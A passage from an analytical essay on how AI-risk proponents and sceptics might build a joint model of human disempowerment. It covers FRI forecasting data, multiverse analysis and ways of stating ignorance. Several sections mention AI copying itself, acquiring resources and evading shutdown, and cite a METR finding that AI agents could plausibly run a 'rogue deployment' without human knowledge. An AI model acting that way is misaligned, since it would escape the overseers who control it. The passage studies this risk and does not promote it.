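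| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

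Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all if AI safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a modeller, because "superforecasters become worried" is not a mechanism by which humans lose or keep their influence.

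Several popular topics mattered surprisingly little to either group's forecasts. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deploying them.

Sceptics could not have expected large changes in their forecasts in any case. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, their forecast should already be higher than 0.1%. FRI therefore also compared how much each question could teach a person with the most that person could learn. The best question provided about 5% of that maximum for the typical proponent and about 10% for the typical sceptic.

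### Whether the answer would bring two people closer

A question can matter a great deal to two people and still leave them just as far apart. FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much closer a pair would be once they knew the answer. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

which adds up what each would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the expected fall in J:

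VOD = J now − [w × J if yes + (1 − w) × J if no]

The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so they need a shared weight, w. FRI calculates w by multiplying their odds together, taking the square root and converting the result into a probability.

The question about copying, acquiring resources and evading shutdown was the best shared crux. FRI calls it "ARC Evals", the former name of METR, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. The report illustrates it with two participants, a sceptic given the alias Blake and a proponent given the alias Yael.

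| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The two groups' shared weight on a yes is 22.2%. J, which measures the gap between them on a logarithmic scale, is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a yes or 0.401 after a no. Its expected value is 0.466, a fall of just over 5%, which is the source of the report's headline finding that its best shared crux would close about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but they seem to have applied the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the ordinary gap. Directly averaging the ordinary gaps after a yes and after a no, with the same weights, gives 21.67 points,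 a fall of about 4.5%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They expect their views to move closer only because evaluators are more likely not to find them, which would reassure Yael.

For the median pair on the question about safety researchers, the expected disagreement would instead grow by about 10%. The proponent would probably see that the researchers had not changed their minds and become slightly more worried, while the sceptic would ignore the answer.

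### Why 5% may not mean the gap is permanent

Even with a result of 5%, some discovery might still settle the dispute. In the eight-model example of firms, a legal floor and a regulator, the proponent's probability of disempowerment at the 0.35 threshold is 0.696 higher than the sceptic's. The gap would fall to 0.60 if both learned that no regulator would correct course, and to zero if they learned that the regulator's cap would hold.

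The proponent puts the odds of correction at one to four, and the sceptic puts them at four to one. Multiplying the odds gives one, so FRI's method gives the two outcomes equal weight. The expected gap is 0.30, a reduction of 57%, and the percentage reduction is the same on FRI's logarithmic scale.

But nobody will learn by 2030 whether regulators can correct course in general. Suppose the two people learn only whether the five-year cap described earlier holds in one industry. The gap would be about 0.57 if the cap held and 0.73 if it failed. The two outcomes again have equal weight, so the expected gap is 0.65, only 6% less than at the start.

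That is close to what FRI found for its best shared crux. The example's numbers are invented, so the similarity isn't evidence about the real participants. But the example shows that two people can disagree mainly about one thing and still expect very little from any early clue to it. FRI's result is therefore compatible both with a dispute that depends largely on one or two forks and with one that has no cruxes at all.

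### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The groups disagreed mainly about when bad outcomes might happen, and their forecasts were closer when FRI asked about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. These included AI-caused extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being below four out of ten. The median proponent gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

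| Period | Proponents | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The sceptics' figures add up to about 40% instead of 30% because the researchers took the median separately for each period. Many sceptics did not think AI was safe, and some said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high.

The FRI question closest to disempowerment was about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. FRI asked participants when, if ever, they expected AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among proponents and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

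The median proponent expected AI to become the main force by 2045 but gave catastrophe by 2100 only a 20% chance. Unless these medians mask large differences among proponents, they must have thought it fairly likely that AI would run the world and humans would survive. Some participants did not consider that a bad outcome. The question about AI becoming the main force also left out whether humans could later regain power, so it covers only part of disempowerment.

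The sceptics gave a late date because they expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still needed people. They were about as confident as proponents in AI's cognitive ability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median proponent gave 88%. Sceptics also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among proponents. The two groups therefore disagreed about how capability turns into power, which a model of disempowerment has to represent.

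### What later events have settled

Nearly all the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, so a question could be settled by late 2026 only if the event had already happened. METR has come close to settling the best shared crux. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge.

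That conclusion does not clearly answer FRI's question, because it concerns agents inside AI companies. The crux is whether evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". One sceptic objected in 2023 that AI might meet these conditions "only barely". The table implies that the median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold after a yes, so the two camps need to agree beforehand on what counts as a yes. In a joint model space, the decision rule would include that definition.

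Outsiders would also struggle to check whether people updated as they had said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. FRI could ask the same people the same questions again, but nobody else can tell which forecasts a particular sceptic made.

The project itself gave some reason to doubt these promises. Proponents often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several became less worried during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this seems inconsistent. The participants may have been honest but bad at predicting their own reactions, which would also weaken a decision rule that relied on such predictions.

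The 2022 tournament is a better test because some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

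Specialists were not more accurate overall, because the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, where they had been too optimistic. The results also could not be used to decide whom to trust about catastrophe, because people who did well on the short-term questions had much the same range of views on long-term risk as people who did badly.

The sceptics in the 2023 project said in advance that the kind of AI progress superforecasters underestimated would barely change their estimates of the risk. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, for example, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12%, against 0.10% if it did not. Proponents may think this is unreasonable, and might argue that superforecasters who underestimated progress should now raise their estimates, but the sceptics can't be accused of inventing their position afterwards. Writing down conditional forecasts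 is therefore useful even when nobody changes their mind.

### Common ground on policy

Two other groups have looked for agreement without asking participants to exchange probabilities in this way. In July 2025, people from opposite sides of the debate met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. One participant had co-written *AI 2027*, and another had co-written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

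*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams wrote together and Asterisk published in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon and to be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agreed that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

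*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagreed about whether very capable AI was coming soon. *AI 2027* has three authors, whose median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. *AI as Normal Technology* expected humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two papers' expectations were similar for the next few years and very different for later, as with FRI's participants. But FRI's groups both expected very capable AI this century and disagreed about what it would do. A joint model built by one set of opponents could therefore leave out the main disagreement between another set.

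The two sides also disagreed about how AI progress works. *AI 2027* predicted that it would speed up sharply once AI could do AI research. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that strong AGI would have to develop through feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. A modeller could not represent both views by changing one number, because the second needs an equation that links progress to how widely people use AI.

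Their agreement on policy similarly leaves open whether the limits they support would hold. All five said that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decisions. This resembles the cap on delegation in the eight-model example. The *AI 2027* side expected controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, unless researchers had worked out how to give it the right goals. The other side had more confidence in such controls. The five were working on measurements that would help to show which future was approaching, but they did not specify any in the article.

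RAND researchers, including Boudreaux, who co-wrote the model of decisive coalitions, took a broader approach. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that preserves meaningful human agency, and enough stability between competing powers to build that way of living. A summary by Fudan University describes the central aim as preserving humanity's capacity to direct its own course.

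That goal is close to the opposite of disempowerment, and most proponents and sceptics would probably support it. It could help them choose an outcome measure because it focuses on human agency rather than extinction. But people can share the goal and still disagree about how likely humanity is to miss it, or about which mechanisms belong in a model. Predd and colleagues want to turn polarised debates into concrete strategies, which is a different task from building a joint model.

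### Why exchanging probabilities is not enough

Most participants in FRI's forecasts seem to have predicted what an event would signal, not what it would cause. Someone who thinks AI regulation reduces risk, for instance, may still become more worried on learning that it has passed, because something alarming must have prompted governments to act. A modeller would therefore go wrong by building a joint model with each crux as a fork and each group's probabilities as weights, since forecasts like this one would make regulation appear to increase the danger from AI.

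FRI's question about economic growth shows that people can disagree about what an event would mean as well as how likely it is. The median proponent gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Participants also had to say how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no difference, with both camps divided. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was on its way.

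Two proponents could therefore give the same forecast and have opposite models in mind. Writing equations would quickly reveal this, because each would need to specify whether growth and human control rise together. The sensible response would be to include both options. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that they may have measured many views of AI risk instead of two.

The camps also tended to arrange their arguments differently. One proponent described sceptics as listing the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplying their probabilities. Proponents instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with an even chance, the sceptic's method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the proponent's gives 94%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and the two sides could discuss individual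 probabilities for weeks without finding the source of the gap.

To build a joint model, the camps would have to put both lists into one diagram. They would need to decide what happens if one safeguard fails but another holds, and which failures tend to occur together. FRI asked about its cruxes one at a time, so its data don't show either. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have more than eight billion possible combinations of answers, too many to forecast one by one. A model can calculate the outcome of every combination from a few equations, but the camps would have to accept those equations as a fair range of options.

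Writing equations would also make people define vague events more carefully. FRI asked about "escalating warning shots", two events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Proponents' median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17%, below their original forecast, when they spent about an hour on a version of it. In the longer exercise, one proponent answered 90% and another 6%. Some may have imagined disasters that humans could barely contain, and others disasters that frightened governments into acting.

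A model has its own weaknesses, because people can judge things they do not know how to put into an equation. FRI's participants could consider politics, human ingenuity and the poor record of past predictions without formally representing them. The two methods would work best together. The sceptics expect centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, because of slow robotics, limited deployment and a long tail of human tasks. Proponents have replied that AI could act through people and computer networks without robots, and could speed up its own development. Each of these points could become a fork in a model. The camps could then run the combinations and see which forks account for most of the 405 years between their median dates.

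## How an agreed model space can still mislead

Suppose proponents and sceptics turn their disagreements into forks, sign off on the same model space, and have a neutral party run every cell. Neither camp can then change the plan to suit the result. But the list of options still largely determines how many cells end in disempowerment, and readers can easily mistake that number for a forecast.

### Counting cells

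In the eight-model example of firms, a legal floor and a regulator, three cells end with human influence, H, below 0.35, and nobody intervenes in any of them. Suppose a sceptic points out that a regulator might set a stricter limit, and the camps replace the single cap on delegation with two, at 0.5 and 0.4.

| Correction | Cells | Long-run H | Cells below 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0, 0.30, 0.30, 0.51 | 3 |
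| Cap at 0.5 | 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 | 0 |
| Cap at 0.4 | 4 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.72, 0.72 | 0 |

Three cells in eight have become three in twelve. The share has dropped from 37.5% to 25%, and nobody has learned anything about firms or regulators. Proponents could do the same. If they split "none" into "no regulator" and "a regulator under the influence of AI" and kept a single cap, six cells in twelve would end in disempowerment. With n versions of no effective correction and m versions of the cap, the share is

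3n / [4(n + m)]

A camp that lists enough versions can push this close to zero or close to three quarters.

Adding options to the space can also trigger a decision rule. The camps in the example agreed to call a result robust if seven of the eight cells matched. Suppose they had instead set the threshold at seven eighths of all cells, to allow for a larger space. With caps at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the space has 24 cells, and 21 of them avoid disempowerment, which is exactly seven eighths. The proponents would then have to concede because of four added caps, each easy to defend.

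Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* that charts of how often each result occurs can create an illusion of probability. Their running example is a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues analysed the data in 1,728 ways and found a statistically significant effect in 37 of them, about 2%. That is a good reason to doubt the claim, because it holds up only under unusual choices. But it does not mean the claim has a 2% chance of being true, since a longer list of ways to exclude outliers would have produced a different percentage.

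Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss one alternative in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, which is to treat any result from a justified analysis as possible, however rarely it occurs. Duplicates cannot distort this reading. But in the example, readers would learn only that H might end as low as 0 or as high as 0.65, which the camps knew before they started.

### Repairing the count

Under the protocol for a joint model space, each camp registers a probability for every option. This solves the problem of the split cap if people use it carefully. The proponent in the example gave the cap a 20% chance of holding. If they divide that into 10% for each of two caps, their probability of disempowerment stays at 0.768. The sceptic's stays at 0.072 if they divide their own probability for the cap too. But someone who fills in the form quickly might give a third to each of the three options, and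 so change their forecast without meaning to.

Climate scientists can base such weights partly on a track record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change moved away from "model democracy", in which every model counts equally, by discounting models that ran too hot over the historical period. *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill* finds that these weights can mislead when scientists apply them to other quantities, such as changes in average precipitation. The problem would be worse for disempowerment modellers. They could give more weight to models that fit school test scores, as Park and colleagues' model does, but a good fit to mathematics scores is no reason to trust what a model predicts about regulators. The weights would still be opinions, so the camps should publish both sets instead of averaging them.

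Another remedy is to group near-duplicates. Climate models often inherit code from one another. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) reconstructed a family tree of 167 models and used it to develop a weighting method. Grouped in this way, the two caps would form one family and count once.

The camps would need to define the families by mechanism before the run. If they instead merged cells with identical endings, the original eight cells would shrink to five, and the result would change from three in eight to two in five. This would combine the two cells that end at 0.30, even though they get there for different reasons. Whether endings look alike also depends on the threshold. The two caps give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.35, but at 0.55 and without a legal floor, only the looser cap ends in disempowerment.

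Reporting by fork needs less judgement. In the example, three of the four models without a cap end in disempowerment, and none of the models with a cap do. Both statements remain true however many caps the sceptics add. *Milliways* (2024) describes software for this kind of reading. It lets people sort and filter results by decision, and displays uncertainty from analysts' choices separately from ordinary statistical uncertainty. The count of three in four still depends on which options the camps listed at the other two forks, though. With so few models, it would be better to print all four endings.

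### Which options belong together

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that many multiverse analyses mix options that should never have been in the same space. They distinguish three kinds of decision:

- **Type E**: there is good reason to think the alternatives are practically equivalent, such as two cut-offs for outliers that exclude almost the same people.
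- **Type N**: there is good reason to think they are not equivalent, because one measures the concept better, estimates a different effect or gives a more precise answer.
- **Type U**: researchers do not know whether the alternatives are equivalent, or suspect that one is better but cannot tell which.

Only Type E alternatives belong in a single multiverse. For a Type N decision, researchers should normally use the better option. For a Type U decision, they should explore the alternatives separately and compare the results.

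Mixing the types can hide a real effect because combinations that include a poor option quickly outnumber those that don't. If a space has five forks with two options each, and one option is clearly better at every fork, only one cell in 32 has the better option at all five. With three options at each fork, it is one in 243.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation raised depression by 0.20 on a standardised scale. They first combined every option they could think of, which gave 19 ways to measure inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four treatments of outliers. The median effect across the resulting 1,216 analyses was 0.01, and only 27% were statistically significant. Someone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

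They then justified each choice, which left two spaces of six analyses each. In one, they assumed that inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, as was true in the artificial data. Adjusting for fatigue would then distort the result, so they did not adjust for it. All six effects were significant and fell between 0.14 and 0.16. In the other space, they assumed that fatigue causes depression and adjusted for it, and the effects were close to zero. The whole dispute therefore depended on whether depression causes fatigue or fatigue causes depression, which the large analysis had obscured. It could not be settled with these data, because both assumptions imply the same pattern of correlations.

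The social media dispute gives a real example. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that Orben and Przybylski's specification curve included more than 15,000 measures of well-being, each made from a few questionnaire items. They estimate that about 80% of the variation in one full 25-item questionnaire is signal rather than noise, compared with 14% for a single item and 39% for four items. Noisy measures usually make associations look weaker than they are.

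The same sorting applies to the regulator. The choice between caps of 0.5 and 0.4 is close to Type E, because it changes no verdict at the 0.35 threshold. Whether there is a cap at all is Type U, because nobody knows if regulators will act and the answer changes most of the verdicts. Del Giudice and Gangestad would therefore examine the cases with and without a cap separately, which amounts to reporting by fork. A cap that every firm obeys from the first day might be Type N, if both camps think patchy enforcement is more realistic.

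The camps would probably classify the legal floor differently. A sceptic might see it as uncertainty about future law. A proponent who thinks people can keep formal authority after losing real influence would say that the floor changes what H measures, from actual influence to something closer to legal rights. On the proponent's view, the models with and without a floor address different questions. Two of the four models without a floor end in disempowerment, as does one of the four with a floor, and the combined figure of three in eight is not an answer to either question.

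Rohrer and colleagues accept these distinctions in theory but doubt that they will settle many arguments. Classifying a choice takes knowledge of the subject and of statistics, social scientists are often uncertain about what causes what, and without preregistration researchers could call options equivalent whenever it suited them. Every researcher might end up with a different multiverse. Camps can reduce this risk by registering their classifications and treating any disagreement as Type U. But if all three forks in the example are Type U, the space splits into eight spaces of one model each, which leaves the camps with no models to count within a space, only a list of eight if-then statements. For disempowerment, that list may be the most accurate description of what the models show.

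Data will rarely reduce the number of options. Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to keep it adequate*, a guide to validating agent-based models, that a model of conditions unlike any yet observed has to rest on knowledge of how the system works. Observations can help to choose between two versions of a model only if the versions predict different things in situations already observed. Troost, Huber and colleagues also judge a model by whether it is adequate for a given purpose. A model that assumes a perfectly enforced cap might be adequate for asking whether a cap would protect human influence, but not for asking whether governments will impose one. Two camps could agree to the same option with different questions in mind, so the written defence of each option should state which question it is meant to answer.

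### What neither camp thinks of

Camps that argue about every fork can still share an unstated assumption, and the choice of camps determines whose doubts the model space includes. In all eight example models, H falls as firms delegate decisions, regardless of who makes the remaining ones. A world in which ten executives make every decision left to humans therefore gets the same score as one in which millions of people share those decisions. A political scientist who studies dictatorships would probably object at once, but the organisers might never invite one if they choose participants by how likely those people think an AI takeover is.

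Early discussion can narrow the list further, because people tend to settle on whatever the first or most senior speaker suggests. Shea, Runge and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*, designed a process to prevent this when several groups model the same epidemic. A decision-maker, such as a public health agency, defines the objectives and the policies to compare. Each group then independently models every policy and reports a full range of outcomes. The decision-maker circulates the results without names, and the groups meet to work out why they differ. Each group then revises its model alone, deciding for itself what to take from the discussion. The decision-maker combines the revised results without asking the groups for a consensus.

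*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen groups contributed 17 models of an American county with about 100,000 people. The groups compared four policies for non-essential workplaces between May and November 2020: staying closed, reopening immediately, reopening two weeks after cases peaked, and reopening once cases fell to a small fraction of the peak.

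The discussion exposed misunderstandings that the organisers had not foreseen. Workplaces that stayed shut throughout were closed for 184 days, but the groups' first answers varied widely because they had counted from different dates. They all agreed in the second round. The organisers had also set the trigger for the last policy at 1% of peak cases, after checking it in their own model. Several groups found that cases never fell that low, which made the policy almost the same as staying closed, so the organisers raised the trigger to 5%. The camps in a joint model space could likewise miss a duplicate until several people had tried to model it.

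The models mostly ranked the policies the same way. All of them predicted the most infections under immediate reopening, but their estimates of how many varied greatly. The combined median was 48,100 infections with immediate reopening and 8,527 with continued closure. Most models' projections had less than half the uncertainty of the combined result, so relying on one model would have made the forecast look too precise. Shea and colleagues later identified 84 real counties of similar size that had kept restrictions in place. These counties had a median of 48 reported deaths, compared with a forecast of 73, and most of their figures fell within the forecast's wide range.

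This is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group that talked before modelling, so we can't tell how much the independent first round helped. The participants also came mainly through one network of disease modellers, and the organisers told them all to assume that schools would stay closed. People who work alone can't copy one another, but they can still share assumptions that come from the same teachers or instructions.

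For disempowerment, each camp could recruit several small teams, and the organisers could add a few people who belong to neither camp. Every team would list its forks and sketch a model before meeting the others. A facilitator would then circulate the lists without names and point out any fork that only one team had listed, since a group discussion could easily overlook it.

The camps could not copy the rest of the process exactly, because the outbreak groups saw everyone's results before revising their models, and the protocol for a joint model space forbids running the full space until both camps have signed. The facilitator could instead share forks and equations in the first round but withhold the results. Teams would still know the results of their own sketches, but the dated lists would show which options they had proposed before they saw anyone else's.

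Agreement on rankings may also be easier to reach than agreement on amounts, as it was in the outbreak trial, and a government choosing between policies needs the ranking most. But the eight models do not all give the same ranking. If the advantage of delegating is constant, a cap alone leaves H at 0.50 and a legal floor alone leaves it at 0.30. If the advantage runs out, the floor is slightly ahead, at 0.51 to 0.50.

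### Bargaining over the space

A model space that two camps negotiate may reflect their negotiating skill as well as their knowledge. Suppose each camp may veto one option. Proponents strike out the legal floor, which they consider an illusion, and sceptics strike out the absence of a regulator, which they consider unrealistic. The exchange looks fair because both have given something up, but it leaves only two different models, each with a cap and no floor. H ends at 0.50 in both, so disempowerment by the 0.35 threshold is impossible in the space the camps have agreed on.

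The protocol avoids this by giving neither camp a veto, but then either camp can do the opposite and flood the model space with near-copies of an option, as with the five caps. Grouping options by mechanism would make flooding pointless, but the camps would then bargain over the groups. They might also trade away difficult forks in pairs and keep only those that threaten neither side, as INTREPID's researchers feared would happen with compromise tests.

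Splitting the difference over a threshold can be just as misleading. If proponents want to count a cell as disempowerment when H falls below 0.35, and sceptics want 0.2, the midpoint is 0.275. Only one cell falls below the midpoint, as at 0.2, because the other two low cells end at 0.30. The compromise looks even, but it produces the same result as the sceptics' threshold, and the decision rule still requires the proponents to concede.

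Experts who advise regulators have met a similar problem. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides* describes how seven experts reached joint judgements using the Sheffield protocol, for which the European Food Safety Authority provides guidance. The facilitator told them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and hearing their discussion, and not to average their views or look for a compromise. This instruction gives people a reason to drop a bargaining position, though each camp may believe that an impartial observer would side with it.

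It also works better for questions of fact than for definitions, and no observation can establish how much influence humans must keep. The camps do not have to agree on that threshold, because they could publish the count for every value: one cell up to 0.30, three up to 0.50, five or six up to 0.65, and all eight above that. Readers could then apply their own definitions, and neither camp would gain by arguing for a particular threshold.

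Camps can also reach agreement in a subtler way, by keeping the decision rule vague. Both might sign the statement that "if a substantial share of plausible models end in disempowerment, governments should treat it as a serious risk". If three of eight models then ended in disempowerment, proponents could say that this share is substantial and sceptics could say that the three models are not plausible, without either side breaking the agreement. Opponents in a dispute have a motive to misread the rule, and the outbreak modellers misread a phrase as simple as "days closed" without one.

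The camps could test their rules on invented results before signing. An arbiter would make up perhaps ten patterns of results and ask each camp separately to write down what each pattern would show. Where their answers differ, the camps need to rewrite the rule. This would take a day or two and does not require running the real models.

### What a joint signature suggests to outsiders

Even if the camps avoid all these problems and publish that three models in eight end in disempowerment, newspapers could accurately report either that experts on both sides approved a study in which most models avoid it, or that it occurs in more than a third of the models. Del Giudice and Gangestad worry that a large multiverse looks exhaustive because of its size, and Rohrer and colleagues add that few readers can criticise hundreds of analyses one by one. A sceptic's signature next to a proponent's would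 make the set of models look even more exhaustive, although the two may have agreed on little more than the arithmetic.

The camps could limit this by stating how much they do not know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you can be sure that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might all have stars too, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

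For AI risk, Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: C, their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N, their certainty that it will not, and I, their ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to the forecasts from FRI's project, in which the median proponent put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%. The sceptic's numbers might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the proponent's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap would come entirely from how strong they consider the case against it and how much they think they do not know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their actual levels of Belief probably differed, but FRI's forecasts could not show how much of the gap came from that difference.

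The method is less convincing when analysts combine opinions. Suppose the proponent and the sceptic in the eight-model example, who put the probability of disempowerment at 0.768 and 0.072, admit no ignorance. Lohn describes three ways to merge such views. Dempster's rule discards the part on which they conflict, Yager's rule counts that part as ignorance, and logarithmic pooling finds a middle position between people who have judged the same evidence.

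| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Yager's rule | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are meant for independent evidence, and two camps that have signed the same models do not have independent evidence. Pooling suits such camps better, but it makes a deep disagreement look like a precise estimate of 34%. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that experts may be less accurate with these numbers than with probabilities because they have had more practice with probabilities.

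The numbers are more useful kept separate. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the model space has left out something that would change the answer. Half of each camp's total probability then counts as ignorance. The proponent's probability of 0.768 becomes a range from 0.38 (Belief) to 0.88 (Plausibility), and the sceptic's 0.072 becomes a range from 0.04 to 0.54. The formula by Ord and colleagues gives the same ranges. Their width shows how much probability lies outside the model space, which a count of cells can't show.

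Belief and Plausibility would therefore make a better headline than "three in eight", as long as each camp's figures appear separately. Readers would still need the results by fork, because Belief and Plausibility don't show that the regulator matters more than the legal floor. The level of ignorance is also a guess, and a reader who doubted the model space more would get a wider range. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce very large Plausibility figures, which could prompt stronger policies. A campaigner could still misuse the figures by quoting 0.54 as the sceptic's own forecast, when most of it comes from the reader's doubts about the models.
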